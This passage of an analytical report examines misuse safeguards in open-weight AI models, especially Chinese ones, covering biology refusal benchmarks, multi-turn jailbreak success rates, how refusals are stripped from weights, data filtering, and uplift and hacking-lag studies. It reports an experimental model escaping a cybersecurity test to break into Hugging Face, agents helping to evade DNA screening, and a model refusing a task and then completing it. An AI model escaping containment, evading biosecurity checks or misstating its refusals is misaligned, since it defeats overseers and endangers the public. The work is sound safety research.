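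Beam answered 97.2% of the harmless prompts, and the other 12 models answered between 97.7% and 100%. Muse Glimmer, which refused more than three-quarters of the dangerous prompts, therefore refused almost none of the harmless ones. This is strong evidence that an open-weight model can refuse dangerous biology prompts and still be useful for the rest of biology. Chinese developers could presumably train their models to do the same.

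Training a model to refuse doesn't seem to take an enormous amount of refusal data either. Reflection AI made a separate model that specialised in safe behaviour and used it as one of the teachers for its model Beam. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the data in that teacher's first round of fine-tuning, and safety tasks had a weight of 5% in the reinforcement learning that followed.

#### Do these models know enough to matter?

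The Beam report includes knowledge tests that partly fill the gap left by BioTIER. One of them, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, covers practical laboratory problems in virology but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. On its 107 text-only questions, GLM-5.2 got 56.4% right and DeepSeek V4 Pro 52%, compared with 21.1% for human experts. A model got a question right only if it picked every correct statement and no incorrect one.

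On another test, about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, Kimi K3, V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max all scored 60%. SecureBio considers a score of 31% better than the typical expert's. This suggests that the Chinese models' answers to BioTIER are not mostly nonsense. But Reflection AI warns that these scores don't show whether a model's help improves a person's work in the laboratory.

Reflection AI also tested the models as agents with tools. In one benchmark, the agent had to redesign ten DNA sequences so that the software used to screen for dangerous orders would miss them. Beam had refused nearly two-thirds of the dangerous BioTIER prompts, but it refused none of these tasks. It usually did badly on them, with an average score of 27.9%. GLM-5.2 behaved similarly in CAISI's cyber tests, where it rejected most malicious requests but worked on every exploit. Refusal training that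 works on questions may not carry over to tasks, though the evidence for biology comes from only ten tasks.

### How V4 Pro could refuse everything and almost nothing

In May 2026, V4 Pro blocked every direct request in FAR.AI's test, including those about biological weapons. On 10 June, it answered about four-fifths of SecureBio's dangerous prompts. Both tests came before DeepSeek's August update, so that update can't explain the difference.

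The wording of the prompts probably explains why FAR.AI and SecureBio got different results. FAR.AI asked directly for help with weapons and attacks. SecureBio's specialists varied how direct their prompts were, so that a model could not do well just by reacting to words like "weaponization". Some of their prompts state a bad purpose, while others read like ordinary messages from a laboratory. In one published example, a researcher wants to rewrite a proposal that a biosafety council has flagged.

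The mix of prompts in a benchmark can greatly affect a model's score. Suppose a model refuses every openly malicious prompt but only one in ten neutral ones. It will score 100% on a benchmark made up entirely of malicious prompts, but 19% if only a tenth of the prompts are malicious and the rest are neutral. V4 Pro's rate of consistent refusal in BioTIER is also 19%. SecureBio doesn't report the actual mix, so the match is only an illustration, but both results could easily come from one model behaving the same way on each benchmark.

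No one has run the decisive experiment of asking V4 Pro for the same hazardous information in both wordings. The difference could also come from how the model was accessed. FAR.AI used DeepSeek's official API, where a filter may have blocked some direct requests, and Marshall and colleagues do not say which service they used. Even so, the wording explanation fits both CAISI's findings in cyber tests and DeepSeek's history. Anthropic reported that R1 answered most weaponization questions even when the intent was clearly malicious. By V4 Pro, DeepSeek had apparently fixed its handling of clearly malicious requests, but much of the rest of the problem remained.

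#### Which wording resembles real misuse

Neutral wording better represents how a careful attacker would ask. In a September 2026 report on misuse of Claude, quoted by Common Dreams, Anthropic warned that sophisticated actors exploit the dual-use nature of biology to keep "plausible deniability". Each of their requests looks beneficial on its own, and the signs of misuse appear only when someone examines the whole pattern.

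Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic stopped several scientists whose research might have contributed to a weapon, but could not establish whether the work was legitimate. The company chose caution because missing a real plot could be so harmful.

Better refusal training alone can't solve this problem, because one innocent-looking question contains little evidence of the user's intent. Only a service's operator can compare it with the account's other questions, and a self-hosted model has no such operator. Openly malicious prompts mostly test how a model responds to impulsive people, who are less likely to have the skill and patience that a biological weapon requires.

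### Closed chatbots over several messages

Closed models also give out biological weapons information if the user is persistent. In July 2026, Cisco's researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation around the restrictions. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) relays this result from a report in *The Wall Street Journal*.

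Constantin's headline adds that attack success rates reached 88%, but this is probably not a figure for biology. It matches the highest rate in a broader Cisco study from May, Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026), which covered many kinds of harmful request. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists some of that study's success rates:

| Closed model | One message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
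| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Closed chatbots give way too, but how easily varies widely between models and also depends on their settings. When Cisco switched on Grok's step-by-step reasoning, the success rate of attacks over several messages fell by 45 percentage points, to about 43%. Nova 2 Lite was harder to break over several messages than with one, so a longer conversation does not always help the attacker.

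In the same month as Cisco's biology test, FAR.AI reported a more favourable result for the best closed models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend on a reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every jailbreak attempt, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. It jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the cost varied more than a hundredfold across the four models.

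FAR.AI's result is compatible with Cisco's because FAR.AI was looking for a universal jailbreak, which has to work on almost any request, while Cisco only needed to steer a particular conversation to a harmful answer. A patient user may therefore get some hazardous information out of Claude even if no easy method bypasses its safeguards on almost every request.

BioTIER offers a fairer comparison with the Chinese models because every model got the same prompts and no model was pressed after refusing. In spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 22 of the 398 dangerous prompts, GPT-5.5 answered 137, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 226 and V4 Pro answered 322. Without any steering, a user could therefore get about a third of the answers from GPT-5.5 and four-fifths from V4 Pro.

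## What a safeguard is worth once the weights are public

A jailbreak leaves the model unchanged, so the user has to add it to each request or the model will still refuse. Someone who holds the weights can change the model so that it no longer refuses, and removability is how easily a person can do this. In the detective-novel example, a reader jailbreaks the model by casting it as a librarian. Removing the safeguard would mean altering his own copy until it names the murderer to anyone who asks.

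A model can resist jailbreaks and still have refusals that are easy to remove. GLM-5.2 was fairly robust to public jailbreaks, but CAISI treats that result as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse, because people who host it themselves can get around its safeguards. CAISI did not test any model with its refusals removed, so it can't say whether GLM-5.2's refusals are harder to remove than DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

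Any difference is probably small. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some specially hardened, and undid the refusals of every one with little loss of general ability. Those models were far smaller than Kimi K3, but larger size doesn't seem to protect a model much. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found that modifications worked about as well on models with 70 billion parameters as on those with 14 billion. AISI describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" for anyone with the weights.

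### The case for ignoring refusal scores

If refusals are this easy to remove, measuring how well open-weight models refuse may seem pointless. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes refusals as a thin layer over dangerous knowledge that stays in the weights. The argument against measuring refusals is that people capable of serious misuse can get the weights, and anyone with the weights can remove the refusals, so refusals protect nobody, however good they are.

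#### Getting the weights and running them

Anyone can download the weights, but running the largest models is expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Even compressed to four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would nearly fill the memory of five Nvidia B300 chips before the model started running. People can rent such chips, so the expense is less of a barrier to someone with a plan and enough money to rent them.

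Many people use open-weight models through a host and never handle the weights themselves. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to hosted models. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight. These customers can't alter the model, and its host can still filter their requests or ban them. Mozilla measured use in tokens, so the ranking mostly reflects heavy commercial customers. It doesn't show how many would-be criminals use hosts.

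Some people who want to misuse these models probably use hosted versions, because access is so cheap. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack on a company network would cost $1.19 with V4 Pro and about $46 with GLM-5.2. These estimates cover an attempt whether or not it succeeds, and GLM-5.2 on average stalled about a third of the way through. A person who wants to avoid being watched has to pay more or use a smaller model that runs at home.

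#### Ready-made copies

Removing refusals used to take time and expertise. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that a recent method has made it far easier. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, listed more than 6,000 models modified this way in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

People who can't remove a model's safeguards themselves can download a version with the safeguards already removed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use such models, found 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face with an average of 15,461 downloads each. That is about 179 million downloads in total, though one person or automated system may account for many of them, and many users want the models for nothing more harmful than violent fiction. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the models as violating its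 content policy.

Taking a model down achieves little once others have copied it. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracked 3,471 original repositories and 8,164 redistributions, an average of more than two per original. But Sokhansanj found that the 20 largest providers accounted for nearly 86% of downloads. Pressure on a few accounts might therefore make modified models harder for casual users to find, even if determined users could still get them.

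The modified copies are imperfect substitutes for a capable model that always complies. The copies Sokhansanj studied answered 74.1% of unsafe requests, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, so removing safeguards often leaves some refusals behind. More than half of the copies came in a file format meant for consumer hardware, which is better suited to smaller models. A small model that answers anything may still know too little to help much with a difficult crime.

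#### No recall

A developer can't repair a safeguard in copies that other people already have. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

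#### Why the conclusion goes too far

Both premises are roughly true of a skilled person with money, and the second is true of many people with neither. But refusals can still protect some people. Someone who asks a hosted model for help on impulse may give up when it declines. So may the customers of a business that builds a chatbot on GLM-5.2, since they have no access to the weights. If neither the business nor its host has added a filter, the refusals trained into the model are the only safeguard those customers will meet. Good refusals therefore matter most on services whose operators have added few safeguards of their own.

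Companies can also weaken these refusals by accident. They often fine-tune an open model, which means training it further on their own data, and Casper and colleagues note that even harmless fine-tuning can make a model more likely to do harm. A company that adapts V4 Pro to answer questions about insurance may end up selling a model with weaker safeguards than the one DeepSeek released.

Some people have good reasons to want fewer refusals. Hall recounts how an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. To investigate, Hugging Face first tried commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model.

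The argument does hold for anyone able to run a modified copy of a capable model. For that person, the original refusal score hardly matters, and the risk depends on what the model knows and can do. A developer who wants to limit what such a person can do has to act before releasing the weights.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A model can't reveal information it never learned, so one safeguard is to remove dangerous material from its training text. To test whether this safeguard lasts, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. For some of them, software first removed documents related to biological threats from the training text. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered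 one on unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge, as an attacker might, by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. After 10,000 training steps (small adjustments to the weights), these models still had much less of that knowledge than the unfiltered one. By contrast, safeguards added after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

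This barrier is modest in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues expect the training data to be the harder part. The datasets and tests they borrowed for the experiment had cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than the fairly harmless substitute they used. But Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, say it is unclear how much the need for data would hinder an attacker.

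Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when given a passage that contained the answer. Adding a second kind of safeguard helped, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant text. This may matter less than it seems, because a person who has found the right document can read it without a model, though a model might still help a novice understand it.

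#### Later results

Newer experiments have had mixed results. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in for harmful knowledge. They removed medical documents from the training text and, at regular intervals during training, also pushed the model away from predicting some of them. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to match one trained on unfiltered text.

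| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering plus suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 521 million parameters | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens | 14 |
| 1.03 billion parameters | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20 |

The ratio grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models. But 2.09 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the text on which the largest model had trained, so an attacker would still need very little data. The figures for filtering alone look far worse than those in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues asked it questions. Kimi K3 is about 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance* and about 2,700 times the size of the largest one in *DETER*.

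*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) is less encouraging. It studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and found that filtering could be reversed with relatively few resources. The researchers therefore withheld their weights and fine-tuning code, and they argue for controls on access to models and data.

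Filtering seems to work best on broad fields of specialist knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it less effective against narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because facts about a virus come from a small set of documents, while a model needs no particular facts to be willing to insult people or obey a bad request. Filtering is therefore unlikely to help much against fraud or harassment, since a model that can write a polite business letter can also write a dishonest one. Hacking is somewhere in between, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

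#### Moonshot's version

The clearest sign that a Chinese developer uses this approach is Moonshot's removal of hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it probably retains whatever K3 learned about hacking in its main training. O'Brien's models, by contrast, lacked knowledge of biological threats. K3.1 Pro has only had less practice at hacking, and anyone with the weights can try to add that practice back.

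The removal also didn't stop K3.1 Pro from becoming very good at hacking. In UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it did about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Closed models were further ahead by October, so Moonshot may have met its aim of not advancing the frontier of hacking ability, but it still gave people who can remove the refusals a model that is better at hacking than they had before.

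### Hardening the weights and delaying their release

Researchers have also tried to train models so that later tampering fails. According to Casper and colleagues, the inventors of these methods often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile training, but independent testers have usually broken the protection within several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues write that an attacker with enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make the work tedious and expensive.

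A developer can at least measure the problem by attacking its own weights before it publishes them. As of August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning. DeepSeek's December policy requires tests without server-side guardrails, which is a useful step, but the tested model still has its trained refusals, which a determined user would remove.

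With staged access, a developer first offers the model on its own service and watches how people use it, delaying the irreversible step of publishing the weights. Chinese companies have begun to do this. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in stages, and Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a hosted service in late October while promising the weights by 4 November. A similar delay with Kimi K3 let UK AISI and CAISI publish their first assessment before the weights were due.

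But a window of less than two weeks is short. Moonshot took more than a month to respond when Mindgard reported jailbreaks of earlier Kimi models, so a warning sent on the first day might have gone unread until after the release. Outsiders with access only to the hosted service also can't test what the weights will do without the host's filters or after someone has modified them. AISI planned its full cyber tests of Kimi K3 for after the weights came out, when the results could no longer affect the decision to publish. Staged access would be more useful if developers gave trusted testers the weights early and committed to waiting for the results.

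### Which safeguards reach which users

Misuse safeguards reach different people depending on how they get to the model and how hard they try.

| User | Developer's own service | Third-party host | Own or rented hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks plainly and gives up after a refusal | Refusals, filters, bans | Refusals, plus any filters and bans the host has added | Refusals, unless the user chose a modified copy |
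| Looks up jailbreaks and modified copies | Filters, bans | Any filters and bans the host has added | Gaps in the model's knowledge |
| Can modify and run the largest models | Filters, bans, until the user leaves | Any filters and bans the host has added, until the user leaves | Gaps in the model's knowledge, until the user fills them |

Nobody has counted how many would-be misusers belong in each row. Filters and bans also work only as well as the operator enforces them, and FAR.AI got harmful answers from V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own service almost every time.

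After a release, safeguards can improve most at third-party hosts. A developer can't add safeguards to a copy on someone's own hardware, but a host can install a filter at any time, for old models as well as new ones. Because so many people use Chinese models through hosts, these filters would protect against far more users than another round of refusal training, though not against the few who can run the largest models themselves.

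## From compliance to uplift: how much the answers help

Someone who runs a modified copy of GLM-5.2 can get an answer to almost any question, but the answer may not bring a crime any closer. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task because they have the model. For a given person and task:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without the model)

In the detective-novel example, suppose 100 readers want to know who the murderer is before they finish the book. Thirty could find out by searching the web. If they can also use the publisher's model, 45 find out, so the average uplift is 15 percentage points. This can happen even if the model answers all 100 readers, because some answers are wrong and others go to readers who would have found out anyway.

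A model must comply to some degree to provide uplift, but compliance doesn't guarantee uplift, because an answer can be wrong, incomplete or easy to find elsewhere. Uplift can even be negative if a confident mistake leads someone to pursue an approach that won't work. A model may also provide some uplift despite stating a refusal. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model sometimes declined a protein-design task and then completed part or all of it.

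Many studies report a ratio instead of a difference. A threefold increase could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%, so a ratio means little without the starting rate. Most studies also compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet, so they don't measure what one more open model adds when others are already available.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from a randomised trial by the research group Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

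A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked without guidance in 39 four-hour sessions. Each task came with a goal but no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

The trial used the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. It is therefore a reasonable guide to what someone might gain from open-weight models of similar ability, which people can run without a provider's filter.

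The process had three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points, but with so few successes, chance could easily explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the true uplift runs from about −10 to +7 points.

Hong and colleagues describe the trial as underpowered because far fewer people succeeded than they had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Even so, the planned uplift of nearly 22 percentage points is well outside the range that fits the results, as is the 15 points that subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted.

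AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a gap that just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Across the four tasks after basic pipetting, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

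Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. A modest benefit is most likely, but the 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be nothing or more than a doubling. The estimate is also rough because they chose this analysis after the trial.

The DNA assembly task shows why a model's willingness to answer is not enough to make it useful. Participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and chemicals, and the models often gave them wrong sequences. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they requested the correct materials about as often as people without it. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

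### Novices at a computer

The same generation of models helped much more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest task. Average accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with AI.

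The paper calls this "4.16×" more accurate, but the figure appears to be an odds ratio. A 5% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a chance of about 18%, which matches the reported accuracy. The novices were therefore about three and a half times as accurate with AI as without it.

The averages hide large differences between tests:

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only |
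|---|---|---|---|
| Practical virology problems | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Designing DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long virology task, key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

In the first two tests, novices with AI scored higher than experts without it. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices could take up to 90. The novice scores on these tests also come from just ten people. They alternated between working with and without AI, so comparing their scores under those two conditions is fairer than comparing them with the experts.

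In the task in the last row, both groups received the published paper on which the task relied, and AI gave participants no advantage. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because participants only had to read the paper, not find it, though some models also refused to help with this task. If that explanation is right, much of the uplift on the other tests came from finding and digesting sources, and a person who already has the right paper gains much less.

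Many of the models did better alone than the novices using them. The novices often failed to get the best results from the models, so practice with AI could increase uplift even if the models stayed the same. Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, although the main models were closed ones from American companies.

In a smaller trial that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, people who used the model did 2.53 times as well on tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon. The trial contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 with its stronger AI Safety Level 3 protections. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier uplift studies as extremely small, some with 8 to 10 participants, so Anthropic's figure is probably imprecise. The trial also measured planning, and a good plan can still fail in the laboratory.

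### The dispute over tacit skill

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice or by watching others and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If making a pathogen depends heavily on such skill, a model's written instructions remove only part of the difficulty. The gap between the results of the laboratory trial and the computer study seems to support this view.

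Brent and McKelvey, two researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, think safety assessments rely too much on the assumption that making a biological weapon takes hands-on skill that is hard to put into words. Their paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), examines a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and past efforts to write down how to produce contagious viruses. From these cases they identify the elements that make a technical project succeed, and argue that a model can explain these elements in writing. They then questioned three models from 2024 and judged their guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA to be accurate. They conclude that models can already guide motivated people towards a biological weapon.

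The Norwegian's success is good evidence that a determined person can sometimes manage difficult practical work, but he built his bomb years before these models existed, so it is weak evidence of uplift. If anything, his case suggests that some people are more likely to succeed without a model than one might assume, which leaves less for a model to add. We also can't infer from one success how many others tried and failed.

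The conversations with the models are more relevant, but they tested the instructions, not whether a person could follow them. Brent and McKelvey could recognise a good answer and knew what to ask next, while most of the novices in the laboratory trial had neither advantage.

However, the trial doesn't prove that tacit skill is the main barrier. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because it takes sterile technique and a trained eye, but more than half of the people without AI learned to do it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, so videos can apparently teach some skills that text can't.

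Some of the trouble with assembling DNA in the trial came from wrong sequences, which is a failure of ordinary written knowledge. The trial used models from 2025, which are now old. Better models may make fewer such mistakes, so uplift could grow even if people's manual skill stays the same.

Other features of the trial make it hard to infer how a real attempt would go. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, so a criminal's task would be harder in those respects. But they worked only half-days for eight weeks, while a committed group could keep going for years. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

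The trial is better evidence than the RAND paper about what novices could do with AI in 2025, because it measured their actual work. It provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer and already have the manual skills. SecureBio's specialists judged that GPT-5.5 probably gives novices limited help because it tends to offer general direction but withhold practical detail. They thought it might still help experienced people identify bottlenecks in their research.

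### What can be inferred about Chinese models

None of these studies reports the uplift from a Chinese model. Hong and colleagues blocked every model except those from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Anthropic tested Claude. Zhang and colleagues name only American models, although their participants could use others. Brent and McKelvey questioned ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Llama is open-weight, so if Brent and McKelvey are right about the guidance it gave, anyone could already download a model with that ability in 2024.

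For Chinese models, the evidence consists of test scores. The models in Zhang and colleagues' study averaged 41.1% on the test of laboratory work with dangerous pathogens when they worked alone. Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max each scored 60% in Reflection AI's later tests, while SecureBio measured 64.7% for the pre-release GPT-5.5. The comparison is rough because refusals lower some models' scores, and the studies may have used different questions. Still, the Chinese open-weight models of late 2026 appear to have at least as much knowledge of practical biology as the models that gave novices a large advantage on computer-based tasks in 2025.

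SecureBio also compared GPT-5.5 with leading open-weight models on the full Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions, some with images. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than any of the human experts and any other model SecureBio had tested, including the open-weight ones. This score is not comparable with DeepSeek V4 Pro's 52% in Reflection AI's tests, which used a smaller set of 107 questions without images.

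A reasonable guess is that novices in a laboratory trial today would gain at least as much from GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as they did from the 2025 models. How much more they would gain is unknown, because higher test scores have not consistently led to greater success in the laboratory.

### How many months behind in hacking

Hacking doesn't require a laboratory, and a model acting as an agent can do much of the work itself. Testers therefore measure what models can do alone instead of running trials with people. For a beginner who has almost no chance of breaking into a network unaided, the model's own success rate is a rough estimate of uplift. An expert who would have got in anyway mostly saves time, which the definition of uplift doesn't count.

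Testers often express the gap between open and closed models in months. In July 2026, AISI matched each open-weight model with a closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. It put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models it had tested from most of 2025.

On AISI's set of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also tested how far the models could get in attacking simulated networks from start to finish. On the main network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

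V4 Pro's lag on the simulated network must therefore have been more than seven months, so AISI's headline range understates DeepSeek's lag. AISI gives these networks less weight because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or just loses track during long tasks.

#### Why CAISI found eight months

In its own evaluation of V4 Pro, CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months. This estimate covers general ability, and hacking is only one of its five equally weighted subjects, alongside software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

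CAISI used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The probability that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and higher when ability is greater. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and compared the progress of American and Chinese models over time.

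On the resulting scale, V4 Pro scored about 800 and GPT-5.5 about 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

How V4 Pro compares with other models depends heavily on the choice of tests. It scored 97% on one mathematics test, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but only 44% on CAISI's private software engineering test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose put V4 Pro level with models released only about two months earlier. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

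The two institutes' estimates are compatible. AISI's range also covers GLM-5.2, a newer model that is better at hacking, and the shortest lags in that range come from short tasks. On the one cyber benchmark in CAISI's V4 evaluation, V4 Pro scored 32%, Opus 4.6 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. This is consistent with AISI's finding that V4 Pro was worse at hacking than Opus 4.6.

Progress from one Chinese release to the next has been uneven. In December 2025, CAISI published scores for several models on the Cybench hacking exercises. DeepSeek R1 scored 16.7%, R1-0528 scored 35.5%, and V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking both scored 40.0%. The American open-weight model gpt-oss scored 49.5%. But K2 Thinking outscored gpt-oss on another cyber benchmark, 50.5% to 42.2%, so it is hard to say which was better at hacking.

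### Kimi K3 in a simulated attack

Kimi K3 surpassed earlier open-weight models in July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table combines K3's results with those AISI reported earlier for closed models on the same network.

| Model | Weights | Release | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full completions in 10 attempts |
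|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | June 2026 | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Leading American models in July 2026 | Closed | – | 28.5 | Up to 7 |

On the network, K3 did slightly better than a closed model released five months before it and worse than one released three months before it. This puts its lag behind closed models at three to five months, although ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate.

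One success in ten is also compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate really is 10% and attempts are independent, a beginner would have a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Repeated attempts cost little with some Chinese models. AISI estimated that tasks both models solved reliably cost an average of $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4 Pro, at advertised prices.

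But real attackers can't always keep trying, because a failed attempt may alert the victim. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It also contained a deliberate route in, and the model started with access to the network. A beginner's chance against a well-defended company would be much lower.

K3 was weaker at developing exploits. It scored 32.2% overall on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The benchmark gives credit for intermediate steps, such as making the target program crash. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models averaged 20.

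K3 succeeded at none of the 41 tasks, so its true success rate on tasks like these is probably below 7%. Someone who relied on it to turn a known browser flaw into a working takeover would therefore almost always have failed, even though its safeguards did not interfere. The American models ran with their filters off, so their scores measure skill rather than how much help an ordinary customer could get.

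### Newer tests, and why the lag is a poor calendar

Later results suggest that open models have kept pace with closed ones but have not caught up. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. The top open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

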